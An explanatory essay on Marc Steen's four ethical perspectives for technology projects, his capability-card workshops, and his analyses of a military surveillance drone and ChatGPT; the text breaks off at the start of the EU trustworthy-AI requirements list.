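# Marc Steen's use of four ethical perspectives to analyse AI and technology projects

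## Who is Marc Steen, and what are the four perspectives?

Marc Steen is a senior research scientist at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, who works on the ethics of data, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). He asks the people who build, buy or use a technology to examine it from four ethical perspectives. Consequentialism involves judging the technology by its good and bad outcomes, while duty ethics starts from obligations and rights. Relational ethics involves seeing people as interdependent and looking at how they deal with one another. Virtue ethics is about the dispositions people need to live well together. Steen uses the four perspectives side by side to get a project team talking, although philosophy courses often present them as rival theories.

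Steen came to ethics from design. According to TNO's profile page, *Marc Steen*, he holds three degrees in industrial design engineering from Delft University of Technology, including a PhD, and a law degree from the Open Universiteit. Before joining TNO, he worked for the electronics company Philips and the telecoms operator KPN. In *Doing Ethics with Marc Steen* (2023), he told the podcaster Ben Byford that his doctoral research was about the ethics designers practise without calling it ethics. He wanted to know how open a designer can be to the people in a focus group when the brief and budget are already fixed. His book *Ethics for People Who Work in Tech* came out in October 2022 but is usually dated 2023. The Weizenbaum Institute's page *Dr. Marc Steen* describes it as his first book and says he used a fellowship in Berlin to prepare another, for a general audience, about how citizens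 can use technology to live well together. TNO's selection of his publications does not yet include a second book. Its newest entries are two journal articles dated 2025, one on ChatGPT and one on the images and conversations through which people make sense of AI.

### Ethics as a process

Steen told Byford that clients and colleagues who asked him for help with ethics often saw it as a hurdle or a rubber stamp. Some wanted advice on data protection. He answered that they needed someone with a legal background, and that compliance was only one part of ethics. Steen himself compares ethics to a steering wheel. In *Technology ethics* (2023), he writes that if the project is a vehicle, ethics helps the team keep it on the road and get it safely from A to B. The comparison mainly implies that a team has to attend to ethics throughout a project, not just once as it would with a hurdle.

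The fullest short account of the process is Steen's 2023 opinion article in Communications of the ACM, *Ethics as a Participatory and Iterative Process*. He proposes three steps as an alternative to two approaches he finds too narrow. One is the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. The other is the checklist, where a team writes down the relevant rules and takes measures to comply.

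The team first identifies issues, meaning ways the project could go wrong or do harm. A handful works best, so the team should group related issues if it has many and look for more if it has few. Next, it organises dialogues about these issues among its own members and with stakeholders outside the organisation. Finally, it makes decisions, tests them in small experiments and accounts openly for the results, before starting the round again. In the interview with Byford, Steen imagines a team that builds a feature differently for two months, monitors what happens and modifies it.

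The team first has to agree on what it is discussing. Early in a project, this may be a sketch or a storyboard, and later a prototype with specifications. Steen also advises people to move between details and broader questions. If they have spent an hour on the details of a user interface, someone can ask about the business model behind it. When a discussion of fairness gets stuck in the abstract, someone can ask how a particular option on the screen would make the product fairer.

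None of this needs much time. In *Ethics as a process of reflection and deliberation*, Steen suggests a two-hour workshop with the project team, which he has half-jokingly called Rapid Ethical Deliberation, or a recurring agenda item at monthly meetings. He borrows most of the process from methods that designers already know. He takes the repeated rounds, in which a team may go back and question the problem it set out to solve, from human-centred design. The practice of bringing stakeholders together to learn what they care about comes from value sensitive design, and the concern with whom a project includes and leaves out comes from responsible innovation.

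Steen objects to checklists only when they replace conversation. He ends *Technology ethics* with his own checklist of the three steps and the four perspectives, because he thinks a list helps people remember to do what they find important.

### Four ways of looking at a project

The four perspectives give dialogues the structure they need. Steen pictures them as the four points of a moral compass. He assigns the familiar trolley problem to consequentialism and the checklist to duty ethics. On that reading, a team that knows only these two tools has been using rather thin versions of two of the four perspectives.

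Steen traces consequentialism to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who founded utilitarianism, its best-known form. Someone using this perspective to assess a project asks what good and bad effects the system will have once it is in use, and whether another design would do better. Steen observes that people with a background in technology or economics often like this perspective, since adding up pluses and minuses seems straightforward.

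Steen's example in the Communications of the ACM article is software for self-driving cars. A team can estimate some of the benefits and drawbacks with reasonable precision, but it must also decide whether to count pedestrians and how much weight to give them relative to the cars' owners. Elsewhere Steen considers cyclists, the workers who extract minerals for the cars, and the residents of a city where owners of expensive cars might buy access to exclusive rush-hour lanes. He also asks what problem the car solves, given that passengers on public transport can already rest on the way and travel more safely. Two designs can have the same net benefit but differ in who enjoys the benefits and who bears the risks, so even with better estimates, a team could not use net benefit alone to decide which distribution is just.

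Steen uses the economists' word "externalities" for the costs left out of the calculation, and defines them as effects that economists choose to ignore. His examples are mines in conflict zones, sweatshops, and dumps abroad where discarded products end up out of sight. His definition is harsh on economists, who use the term for costs and benefits that market prices don't reflect. Many of them have argued for taxes or rules that would bring such costs back into the price, and Steen's own remedy, regulation that promotes including them, is similar. Under either definition, whoever decides which effects a project counts determines much of the result before anyone starts to calculate.

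Duty ethics, also called deontology, takes its modern form from Immanuel Kant, and its key principles are respect for human dignity and human autonomy. Here the team asks which duties the organisations involved have, and which rights other people hold against them. Steen imagines a municipality that wants cameras in public spaces, with software to recognise number plates and faces. The municipality has a duty to keep citizens safe and a duty to respect their privacy. Steen rejects the common assumption that it must trade one for the other. He points out that campers had to choose between a roomy tent and a light one until light fabrics and flexible poles let manufacturers offer both. A camera system can likewise collect only the data its purpose requires. Because the client is a public body, he also asks whether its goals are legitimate, whether the system can help to reach them, and whether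 the harm to privacy is in proportion to the benefit.

Duty ethics is difficult because duties and rights conflict, and someone has to decide how far each extends. Invention does not always resolve the conflict. Steen himself discusses SyRI, an algorithm Dutch authorities used to look for benefits fraud. The government had a duty to spend public money carefully, and citizens had a right to respect for their private and family life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Hague District Court weighed the two in 2020, found that the use of SyRI violated that right, and banned it. Sometimes the right course is to stop a system altogether, which the comparison with the tent leaves out.

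Bentham and Kant both wrote during the European Enlightenment. In *Alternative perspectives*, Steen argues that their theories adopted its view of people as separate individuals and an objective, calculating outlook on the world. Relational ethics starts instead from people's interdependence. It has no single founder. Steen dates its emergence to the care ethics of the 1980s, and he uses the term to also cover feminist ethics, the African philosophy of Ubuntu, and Confucian and Indigenous thought. The team asks how the technology will change the way people treat each other, and who will gain or lose power through it.

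The example in the 2023 article is "smart" devices in the home. Companies typically design them to catch and hold attention, so people look at a screen when they could be talking to the person across the table. Steen suggests a timer that users can set to remind them of their intention when the time is up. He recognises that this feature calls for a different business model, because it would reduce the attention that companies funded by advertising sell.

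Steen's *Technology ethics* illustrates the question about power more clearly with a case in which an algorithm puts a red flag before someone's name for possible violence or tax fraud. The police officer or tax inspector then approaches that person differently, and the person cannot easily get rid of the flag, even after an investigation has proved it wrong. Relational ethics directs attention to this encounter and to the power that the organisation with the algorithm has gained at the expense of the people it assesses. In a tally of outcomes, the same case might appear as one false positive among many.

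This perspective is hard to use because everyone is connected to someone else. A team must decide whose relationships to consider, without a calculation or general rule to rely on. The answer depends on the people and the situation. Critics may see that as a weakness, but it also appeals to Steen because it forces a team to look at the actual setting in which people will use the technology.

Virtue ethics predates the Enlightenment. Its Western form starts with Aristotle, and Buddhist and Confucian traditions have their own versions. Steen follows the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who applied it to new technologies in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016). Vallor recommends it for technologies so new that their outcomes, and the duties and rights around them, are still unclear. A virtue is a disposition to think, feel and act well, and people acquire it through practice; Steen told Byford that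 virtues are little more than cultivated habits. The team therefore asks whether a technology helps or hinders people in developing the virtues they need.

For Aristotle, each virtue has a "mean", the fitting expression of it in a given situation, between too little and too much. The mean is not mediocrity, and it can differ between people in the same situation because their abilities differ. Suppose someone sees one person beating up another. A strong bystander shows courage by stepping in and would be cowardly to stay out of it. For someone who is not strong, interfering would be rash, and it is courageous to keep a distance and call the police. Steen returns to this example in *Ethical perspectives on ChatGPT*.

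Steen's project here is a social media app, for which he picks out three virtues: self-control, empathy and civility. Self-control depends on whether the app leaves people in control of their own goals or the company uses it to pursue its goals through them. Empathy depends on whether users learn what others think and feel or end up in a bubble that feeds their anger. By civility he means the ability to discuss matters of shared concern and work towards some common good, not just good manners. A developer who takes these virtues seriously would build an unusual app. It might ask users at the start what they want to achieve and how many minutes they want to spend, and, before they share a message, whether they are sure it is true. Steen concedes that here too the company would probably need another source of income, such as users who pay.

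Steen calls virtue ethics his favourite of the four because it is hopeful about people's capacity to learn and applies to the makers of a technology as well as its users. A developer may need courage to raise an awkward concern, or self-control to leave out an attractive feature that invites misuse. It is hard to work out which virtues a situation calls for and where the mean lies, and people get better at this only with time. Steen says less about such difficulties than about those of Bentham's and Kant's theories. In *‘Doing’ technology ethics*, a largely favourable review of the book, the philosopher Andrew Rebera (2023) notes that the chapters on consequentialism and duty ethics have sections on limitations and critique, while those on relational ethics and virtue ethics do not.

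### Where the set of four comes from

In his Communications of the ACM article, Steen introduces the four perspectives as the ones that people typically use, and cites a 2011 textbook for engineers by the Dutch ethicists Ibo van de Poel and Lambèr Royakkers. Its chapter on normative ethics covers utilitarianism, Kantian theory, virtue ethics and care ethics, according to the table of contents at the bookseller Schweitzer Online. Steen's main change is to widen care ethics into relational ethics. The textbook has since moved in a similar direction. Its second edition, *Ethics, Technology, and Engineering* (2023), includes Ubuntu and Confucianism among its frameworks, according to the publisher's description. Steen and Van de Poel also wrote two articles together in 2021, one of them on virtue ethics in responsible innovation.

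Tying several ethical theories to a stepwise procedure is not new either. The textbook does this with its "ethical cycle", which encourages students to consider different viewpoints on a case and reach a reasoned judgement. Steen's contribution is in how he uses the set. He writes for people in the middle of a project, and *Ethics for People Who Work in Tech* addresses managers, marketers, policy makers and buyers of software as well as developers. The central part of the book pairs each perspective with one of the four cases above. Each pair opens with a scene in which people try to bring ethics into their work. Steen explains in his 2024 summary of the book that he wrote these scenes to show how complex and occasionally awkward that is, without marking anyone's approach as right or wrong. Rebera describes the difference from a textbook well when he writes that Steen offers perspectives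 and not theories. A developer can ask both Bentham's question and Aristotle's without becoming a follower of either.

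## Why combine four perspectives, and what do care ethics and the capability approach add?

Steen compares using several ethical perspectives to walking around an object and seeing another side from each new position. A team that only adds up benefits and harms may never ask whether people have a right to refuse the system. If it only checks rights, it may miss how the system changes the way colleagues treat one another.

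Steen and his co-authors make this case in their analyses of a drone and of ChatGPT. They also report that project teams already use several perspectives without saying so. People discuss a product's advantages, then a privacy rule, and occasionally how an automated service will affect contact between staff and customers. Computer scientists are used to utility functions, which put a number on how good a result is, and lawyers are used to duties and rights. Relationships and character come up far less often, and Steen and his colleagues hope their method will draw more attention to both.

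These observations come from first-hand experience of projects, without counts. They show that people mix perspectives, but not that they should. A better reason for naming the perspectives is that it helps people notice when they are talking past each other. If a manager defends a system because most customers will benefit, and a colleague objects that some customers never agreed to it, more figures about the benefits will not answer that objection.

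In his book, Steen says that the team on one of his projects did something like relational ethics without knowing it. Rebera wonders why a team would then need the theory. He answers that people can learn from a little theory that some of their habits of thought rest on assumptions. For example, someone who has learned that the view of people as separate individuals has a history can question it.

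### What each perspective brings out

Steen and his co-authors on the drone paper use five concepts from the philosopher Mark Alfano's *Moral Psychology* (2016) to describe the differences between the perspectives more exactly. The earlier case of the tax inspector and the red flag can illustrate them. Patiency means being acted upon, as the flagged citizen is. Agency is the ability to act and choose, which the inspector exercises when she decides whether to investigate. Sociality covers the relationships involved, here those between the inspector, the citizen and the authority that runs the algorithm. Reflexivity is people's ability to examine themselves, for example when the inspector asks whether the flag has made her suspicious before she has seen any evidence. Temporality refers to how things develop over time. For example, the flag may still be there years after an investigation has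 cleared the citizen.

The drone paper links utilitarianism mainly to patiency, because utilitarians are concerned with harm to the people affected. It adds temporality and sociality, since consequences unfold over time and affect relationships. Agency is the main concept for duty ethics, with reflexivity second because of Kant's emphasis on reason. Relational ethics is mostly about sociality and how relationships change, though harm to a relationship also involves someone who acts and someone who is affected by the action. The paper connects virtue ethics with temporality, because people need time to learn, and also with agency and sociality.

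The five concepts don't separate the four perspectives neatly, because sociality and temporality each appear under three of them. Some of the omissions are debatable. Rights protect people on the receiving end, so patiency surely belongs to duty ethics as well, and nobody can cultivate a virtue without some reflection on their own conduct, a point acknowledged in the drone paper. The scheme is best read as a description of what each perspective emphasises. A team can still use it to check for gaps, such as when an hour's discussion has covered only what a drone's operator can do and not the people below the drone.

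### Can a team combine incompatible theories?

Philosophers have good reason to treat consequentialism and duty ethics as rivals. Both theories are meant to settle which actions are right, but they can give opposite answers, so they cannot both be correct. A standard example, which the drone paper also uses, is a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. If only the number of lives matters, the surgeon should do it. A follower of Kant would object that nobody may use a person merely as a means, however many others would benefit.

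Steen and his co-authors accept that one may call the perspectives incompatible in theory, since their assumptions and reasoning differ. But they argue that people can combine them very well in practice, because each draws attention to a different aspect of a project. They warn against mixing the reasoning of one perspective with that of another, for instance by calculating how much one group's right is worth compared with another's. They consider this inappropriate in both duty ethics and consequentialism. A duty ethicist sees a right as a claim that others have to respect, not an amount, whereas Bentham, a consequentialist, calculated pleasure and pain.

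This rule needs interpretation, because people often weigh rights. The judges in the SyRI case did so, and Steen himself wants a municipality to ask whether its cameras are proportionate. The difference is presumably that a judge gives reasons why one consideration should prevail in a particular case, and others can contest those reasons. A score of 7 for privacy and 8 for safety leaves them out. On this reading, Steen's rule excludes a common numerical scale but still allows judgement.

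The rule also partly answers a complaint in Rebera's 2023 review. Steen warns in his book against confusing the perspectives, but Rebera finds no clear explanation of what confusing them would mean. Steen and his colleagues discussed one example in 2024, calculating with rights, but did not offer a general test. It remains unclear, for instance, whether a team confuses the perspectives when it counts loss of privacy as one of a system's harms, as many people would do automatically.

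Rebera nevertheless defends the combination, arguing that Steen offers perspectives rather than theories. This defence works well for the first step of Steen's process, in which a team identifies issues. Questions about outcomes and questions about rights do not contradict each other, and asking both produces a longer list of issues. The defence works less well for the last step, when the team has to decide and the answers to its questions may support opposing decisions.

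Suppose the municipality with the cameras finds that face recognition would help the police locate missing children sooner. The expected outcomes are good, but the system would scan everyone who walks past, and most of them have no connection with any search. Steen would first look for a better design, as with the tent that is both roomy and light. The municipality could switch on the recognition software only after someone reports a child missing, and immediately delete all faces other than the child's. This would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because the cameras would still scan passers-by during a search. A small experiment, which Steen also recommends, could show how many children the police find this way, but the municipality would still have to judge whether that number justifies the scanning.

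Steen's work with two philosophers at Delft University of Technology suggests another answer. In *Virtue Ethics for Responsible Innovation*, Steen, Sand and van de Poel (2021) discuss the tension between responsibility, which people associate with care and caution, and innovation, which they associate with risk and speed. They propose practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, as the virtue that helps people deal with this tension. A person with practical wisdom expresses the other virtues, such as courage and justice, in a way that fits the context and their own role and abilities.

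This is a reasonable description of what good decision-makers do, but it relies on practical wisdom, which comes from virtue ethics, one of the four perspectives. If practical wisdom settles every disagreement among the others, virtue ethics ranks above them, and a consequentialist could fairly object. Relying on practical wisdom also leaves open which members of a team have it. The drone paper ends with a similar question, about whether an individual soldier, a commander or someone higher up should set priorities among the perspectives, and leaves it to further research.

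A team facing such a conflict can first check whether people disagree about facts, such as how often the software misidentifies someone, and then look for a design that meets both concerns. If the conflict remains, whoever has the authority to decide should explain which concern they overrode and why. That would fit Steen's demand that teams account openly for their decisions, but it would not give them a rule for making those decisions, and he does not claim to have one.

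### Care ethics and its wider family

Care ethics took shape mainly through the work of American women. The psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) criticised Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which ranked reasoning from abstract principles of justice as the highest stage. In Gilligan's interviews, some people, especially women, described moral problems as conflicts between responsibilities to particular others. She argued that this way of reasoning was different but no less mature. In 1984, the philosopher Nel Noddings analysed caring as a relation between two people, in which the carer attends to the other's needs. For Noddings, the relation is complete only when the other person recognises the care. Virginia Held's *The Ethics of Care* (2006), which Steen cites, treats care as both a practice and a value, and extends it from families to politics and relations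 between countries.

Gilligan, Noddings and Held object to a picture of moral life in which independent adults meet as strangers. Everyone needs care to survive at the start of life, and many people need a great deal of it again later. Bentham and Kant were concerned with other people, but in their theories it mostly doesn't matter who those people are, whereas in care ethics it matters very much whether someone is one's child, patient or neighbour. Steen therefore places care ethics under relational ethics, as a corrective to Enlightenment individualism.

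In *Alternative perspectives*, Steen writes that care ethics can be understood as "a reaction or addition" to the older theories. His method depends on treating it as an addition, because someone who thinks that Bentham and Kant started from a false picture of human beings has little reason to spend a quarter of a workshop on each of them. In the drone paper, he and his co-authors go further and present relational ethics as a remedy for the difficulties of comparing very different values and reconciling duties. This promises too much, because knowing the people involved gives a team better reasons for a decision, but the team may still have to disappoint some of them.

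Care also appears in Steen's account of virtue ethics, where he takes it from Shannon Vallor's list of twelve "technomoral" virtues, which also includes honesty, humility, justice and courage. As a virtue, care is a person's disposition to meet the needs of others and help relieve their suffering. Held resists classifying care this way because virtue ethics is primarily about individual character, while care ethics is about the relation between people. If a home-care organisation introduces scheduling software that allows fifteen minutes for each visit, a team that thinks of care as a virtue will look at whether nurses can remain patient and attentive. A team that also uses care ethics would ask whether clients see the same nurse twice, and who decided on fifteen minutes. Steen's use of both meanings is therefore helpful, as long as the team knows which one it is discussing.

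It is harder to justify one label for all the traditions that Steen counts as relational ethics. He and his colleagues acknowledge that these traditions are very diverse, but argue that they all understand people as fundamentally relational. That is true, but they disagree about which relationships are good. Many Confucian thinkers give children extensive duties towards their parents, while a feminist critic might ask why it is usually the daughter who gives up her job to fulfil them. A team designing technology for elderly people who live with their families could therefore reach opposite conclusions within the same perspective, depending on which tradition it followed.

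The label also groups these traditions by their contrast with the Enlightenment, although Confucius lived more than two thousand years before it, and Steen also mentions Confucianism under virtue ethics. This isn't a serious problem in a two-hour workshop, where people use "relational ethics" mainly as a reminder to discuss relationships and power. But when a project affects, say, an Indigenous community, using the label doesn't replace learning what its members think.

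### The capability approach as a way to state the goal

Steen turned to the capability approach because a team needs to know what a project is for before judging it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, the economist Amartya Sen introduced the idea in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed her own version. Sen objected to measuring well-being by income or possessions, because people with the same goods can have very different lives. He proposed looking at what people are really able to do and be.

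In *How the Capability Approach can help Designing for Values*, Kimhur and Janssen use a bicycle to explain the main terms. The bicycle is a resource. Cycling is a "functioning", something a person actually does, and the real opportunity to cycle is a capability. To have that opportunity, the bicycle's owner must also be physically able to ride and have learned how, the roads must be safe enough, and the people around her must accept her cycling to work. These "conversion factors" determine whether someone can turn a resource into a capability. Even then, she may prefer to walk. Supporters of the approach want to expand people's options and leave the choice to them.

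Nussbaum later named ten capabilities that she thinks every human being is entitled to. People should be able to live a life of normal length, in good health and with bodily integrity. They should be able to use their senses, imagination and thought, form emotional attachments, and plan their own lives. The list also includes belonging and respect, concern for other species, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. Sen prefers to leave the choice of capabilities to public discussion.

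Steen uses the capability approach to describe the goal of innovation, not as a fifth perspective, although it could serve as one, since Sen and Nussbaum use it to judge whether societies are just. Rebera notes that in Steen's book, responsible innovation means creating conditions in which people can extend capabilities and cultivate virtues, so that they can live well together. Once a team has described its goal in these terms, it can examine that goal from all four perspectives by asking how many people will gain the capability, whether anyone is entitled to it, whose help it depends on, and what people need to learn to use it well.

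The capability approach is in some tension with relational ethics, because capabilities belong to individuals. Kimhur and Janssen reply that the approach is individualistic only in the sense that every person matters. It does not imply that people live independently of each other, and many of the conversion factors are social. Their reply is convincing about whose well-being counts, but a care ethicist might still say that some goods, such as a friendship, exist between people and do not divide neatly into one capability for each person.

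### The capability cards and their trial at TNO

In 2014, Steen, van Genabeek and van der Klauw turned the idea into a workshop for their colleagues at TNO, described in *Introducing the Capability Approach in Innovation Projects*. They worried that project teams concentrate on output, such as the design of a new health programme, and lose sight of the outcome, a group of people becoming healthier. The workshop has five steps of five to ten minutes each. An example invented here, a programme about loneliness among older people, shows how the steps fit together.

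1. The participants describe the ultimate goal as a situation in people's daily lives. Older residents of a town might see friends or neighbours every week.
2. They decide which capabilities these people need, with the help of a set of cards based mainly on Nussbaum's list. Blank cards allow them to add their own. They lay the cards on the table and draw arrows for cause and effect, perhaps from "mobility" to "social support", and discuss which capabilities are means and which are ends.
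3. They work out which organisations have to change. A home-care provider may need to train its staff, or work more closely with the local bus service.
4. Only now do they discuss what the project itself should deliver to help those organisations, such as a training course or a booking system.
5. They summarise the result in one sentence that runs in the opposite direction, from the project's output through the organisations and capabilities to the goal.

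The order of the steps prevents a team from starting with the product it already wants to make. For example, a developer who wants to build an app for lonely people has to wait until the fourth step to propose it, and by then the group may have concluded that the town needs a bus instead.

Steen and his two colleagues tried the method in five workshops of three people each, and held three follow-up interviews. The participants were programme and project managers, researchers and business developers who worked on health and employment. They said the method made it easier to talk with people from other disciplines, to discuss long-term goals with less interference from internal politics, and to ask why they were doing a project at all. Some appreciated that it led to positive goals, such as helping people develop social support instead of "countering isolation".

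The card arrangements were more informative than the praise. TNO had treated health and participation in work and society as separate topics, and people often regard health as a goal in itself. In two of the workshops, participants placed health among the means to something else, such as happiness or taking part in society. In another, they left health out entirely. So the exercise can lead professionals to question the stated purpose of their field, at least briefly.

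It proves little beyond that. The authors tested their own method on colleagues and relied on what those colleagues told them. They report no follow-up to see whether any project changed, and no comparison with an ordinary planning meeting, which might also have helped people from different departments understand each other. They list twelve benefits and no drawbacks. Better evidence may be hard to get because, as Kimhur and Janssen point out, designers deal with capabilities that people do not have yet and that nobody can observe directly, but a researcher could observe whether a team changed its plans.

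Another limitation is that professionals chose the capabilities without the older or unemployed people whom such programmes should help. In *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, Cenci and Cawthorne (2020) criticise design projects in which designers or funders pick the values or take them from a ready-made list. They favour Sen's version of the capability approach, in which as many of the people concerned as possible deliberate about what matters. Steen's cards are somewhere in between. They start from Nussbaum's list, but participants can ignore cards, add new ones and argue about the arrows, and an organiser could invite other participants.

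Steen returned to the subject in a 2016 article in the journal *Design Issues*. The philosopher Naomi Jacobs credits the cards to this article and recommends them as a tool that designers and stakeholders can use together to select and specify capabilities. In *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020), Jacobs combines Nussbaum's list with value sensitive design. Steen's workshop ends with a description of what a project should deliver, while Jacobs's method goes on to translate capabilities into norms and then into technical requirements.

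Jacobs discusses a hypothetical chatbot for people with mental health problems. One relevant capability is having meaningful and respectful relationships with others. She derives from it the norm that people should be able to have confidential conversations, and from that norm a requirement to encrypt the messages. She also looks at conversion factors. Some users find it hard to put their feelings into words, some fear stigma, and some have no private place to use a phone. Jacobs argues that if the chatbot leaves one of these groups below an acceptable level of an important capability, the design may be unjust as well as inadequate.

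Capabilities can conflict too. Good health, another relevant capability, suggests that professionals should monitor conversations so that they can step in during a crisis, but encryption would prevent this. Nussbaum does not allow people to trade one capability for another, so Jacobs looks for a design that secures an adequate level of both. She suggests an emergency contact, a panic button that connects the user to a human professional, or a test at the start that refers people with severe problems elsewhere. Steen's tent comparison applies here too, and the proposals are worth trying. However, a person in crisis may not press the button, and someone can call the emergency contact only if a person or a program has noticed the danger in the messages. Where no design secures both capabilities, Nussbaum calls what to do next "a purely practical question", so the team faces the same decision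 as when two perspectives disagreed.

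## How does Steen analyse an AI system with the four perspectives?

Steen has published two long worked examples of his approach, each with three co-authors. One, published online in 2022, is about an unarmed military surveillance drone, and the other, from 2024, is about OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The drone paper uses the perspectives to develop design ideas, whereas the ChatGPT paper uses them to find problems with a product that many people already use. Steen and his co-authors based both papers on their own analysis, without testing the drone's screens on soldiers or studying how people use ChatGPT.

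### An unarmed drone on a peace mission

The drone paper is set in a fictional state where a separatist group uses terrorism against the population. The government has asked for help, and the United Nations Security Council has mandated a group of countries to restore security, justice and peace. Two of their soldiers use a drone to watch an area. One leads the team and talks to headquarters, and the other operates the drone through a decision-support system on a tablet-like device. The drone has cameras and other sensors but no weapons. It plans its own route, circles a building to see it from several sides, and flies back to its launch site if someone jams its radio.

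The authors deliberately left out weapons because the debate about autonomous weapons is so polarised that it can overshadow other moral issues. An unarmed drone still raises many of these. If the operator classifies someone in the picture as an enemy fighter, a commander may later decide to use lethal force. The soldiers therefore have to distinguish fighters from civilians, keep any force in proportion to its aim, and take precautions. Villagers may also feel threatened when the drone flies low over their homes.

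Steen and his co-authors want the soldiers to have "meaningful human control", which requires human perception and judgement in morally important decisions. The machine steers the drone better than the soldiers do, but soldiers who follow the screen without thinking have no real control. Steen and his co-authors adopt the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's idea that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a design can have a lot of both. In their scenario, the drone flies itself and the soldiers judge what it has found. To be responsible for that judgement, the soldiers need information about the situation and the freedom to act on it.

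### Four versions of the drone and its screen

For each perspective, the authors imagine how the drone would behave and sketch what the operator would see. They say the sketches are illustrations and that nobody should build them unchanged.

The consequentialist version, which the paper discusses in its utilitarian form, adds up pros and cons. The drone does this for simple manoeuvres, and the screen helps the soldiers with harder decisions. In the sketch, the drone has found an object it cannot classify. A small green bar shows likely benefits for local civilians, and a large red bar shows the risk to the soldiers. The operator can also change the scope of the estimate. The smallest setting covers less than a kilometre and less than an hour, and the largest covers up to 100 kilometres and 48 hours, with more uncertainty. This is useful because the operator can see and change which effects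 the system counts.

A drone cannot have a good will in Kant's sense, so the authors use what they call a watered-down version of duty ethics. The drone follows rules, such as staying inside a certain area or proposing a closer look when it detects an immediate threat to the soldiers. The screen shows duties and rights that may be relevant, for example under the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in war, and the soldiers decide whether they apply. The operator can also consult a commanding officer through the screen, which leaves a record for reconstructing the decision later. The authors recognise that autonomy, a central idea in duty ethics, is complicated for soldiers, who have to obey orders but also interpret them.

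From the perspective of relational ethics, the drone's flight is a form of communication. The drone would fly around a religious building or a cultural event instead of over it to show respect, much as UN soldiers wear blue helmets to show that they are there to protect people. If the operator looks at a hospital, the screen shows the manager's name and photograph and explains that an attack would disrupt the hospital's work as a local employer and distributor of food and water. The authors warn that people may lose trust in a drone that flies considerately one day and behaves differently the next, and that the information on the screen could be wrong because fighters may pose as civilians. Another problem is that a photograph makes one person vivid, while others whose names are in no database remain anonymous.

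Virtue ethics is the hardest of the four perspectives to build into a machine, and the authors say that morality happens within people. They imagine a drone that keeps track of its contributions to missions and learns from other drones. It would start from general rules and then adjust its behaviour by trial and error, tallying the pluses and minuses. This is really a mixture of duty ethics and consequentialism, as the authors more or less acknowledge. Their screen is more plausible, as it reminds the operator of virtues the situation may call for and refers to an exemplary soldier, such as "Lieutenant Jones in Peace Mission, 2018", whose case the operator knows from training.

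The screen works better than the drone in all four versions because it gives a person something to think about, while the drone needs rules or numbers that someone has already chosen. The paper's only calculation illustrates this difficulty.

### Should the drone fly high or low?

In this example, the drone scores each option on the safety of the soldiers (t), the sentiments of the local population (p) and its own ability to return to base (r). It multiplies the scores by weights of 5, 3 and 1 and adds them up to get the utility, u:

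u = 5t + 3p + 1r

Flying high scores 2 for the soldiers' safety, 0 for local sentiment and 2 for a safe return, so u = (5 × 2) + (3 × 0) + (1 × 2) = 12. Flying low is equally safe for the soldiers, but it may upset the population and makes the return slightly harder. Its scores are 2, −2 and 1, so u = (5 × 2) + (3 × −2) + (1 × 1) = 5. The drone therefore flies high.

Flying high wins with any positive weights, because it is just as good as flying low for the soldiers' safety and better on the other two measures. A dilemma would arise if flying low had an advantage, perhaps because the cameras could then spot an ambush. The last row of the table shows such a case, which is not in the drone paper. It raises the score of flying low for the soldiers' safety from 2 to 4 and leaves everything else the same.

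| Option | t | p | r | u if t has weight 5 | u if t has weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying high | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Flying low, in the drone paper | 2 | −2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Flying low, with a safety advantage | 4 | −2 | 1 | 15 | 7 |

Flying low now wins by 15 to 12 if the soldiers' safety has a weight of 5, but loses by 7 to 8 if the weight is 3. The two options tie at a weight of 3.5. The result depends on whether the soldiers' safety should weigh more or less than that, which the formula does not determine. According to the paper, the weights have to fit the mission's rules of engagement and the values of both the soldiers' home country and the country they are in. Those countries could easily disagree, since one has soldiers at risk and the other has villagers under the drone.

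Steen and his co-authors call their example a gross simplification. They point out that a real system would have many more factors and uncertain outcomes, and that the safety of soldiers and the trust of a population may have no common measure. However, they chose numbers for the example that avoid the problem of weighing such values against each other.

They also think it reasonable to leave the choice of altitude to the drone. In a later book chapter that Steen co-wrote, *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) instead want people to make all moral decisions, which they define as decisions that affect human values. They describe two ways to do this with a surveillance drone. A soldier can take over when the drone comes across civilians, and choose between a thorough inspection at low altitude and more privacy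 for the people below. Or, before the mission starts, a soldier can forbid low flights over civilians.

The chapter's approach is better, because flying low over a village clearly affects the people who live there. Even if whoever sets the weights has already made the moral decision, the drone would still have to estimate how upset the villagers are, and with weights of 5, 3 and 1, a small error in that estimate could reverse a close result. A ban on low flights over civilians depends much less on the drone's estimates.

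### Would soldiers have time for four perspectives?

The authors expect the perspectives to be useful in briefings, debriefings and training, when people have time to consider each one. They are less sure about using them during an operation. Soldiers might use the perspectives one after another in order of priority, or divide them among several people, although the team in the scenario has only two members. The authors leave open who would set the priorities. This matters for the design too, because an operator who sees a red bar, a Geneva Convention article, a hospital manager and Lieutenant Jones at once may need to know which to look at first.

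Van Diggelen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a simulated mission in virtual reality, working with an unarmed robot dog that helped to search for victims after an explosion. A week later, the researchers discussed the soldiers' values with them in a workshop. Several soldiers said that human control was important but should not increase their workload, for example by making them approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing.

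The researchers did not use the screens from the drone paper, so their study cannot show whether those screens work. But it suggests that soldiers would first want to know where the drone is and what it is doing, and that four more kinds of information could burden them. The researchers concluded that more decisions should be made before the mission, which fits the drone paper's idea of using the perspectives in briefings.

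### A grid for ChatGPT

For the ChatGPT paper, Steen and three colleagues at TNO started from a list of requirements that already existed. It comes from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which this group of advisers wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The list has seven key requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make their own informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system.
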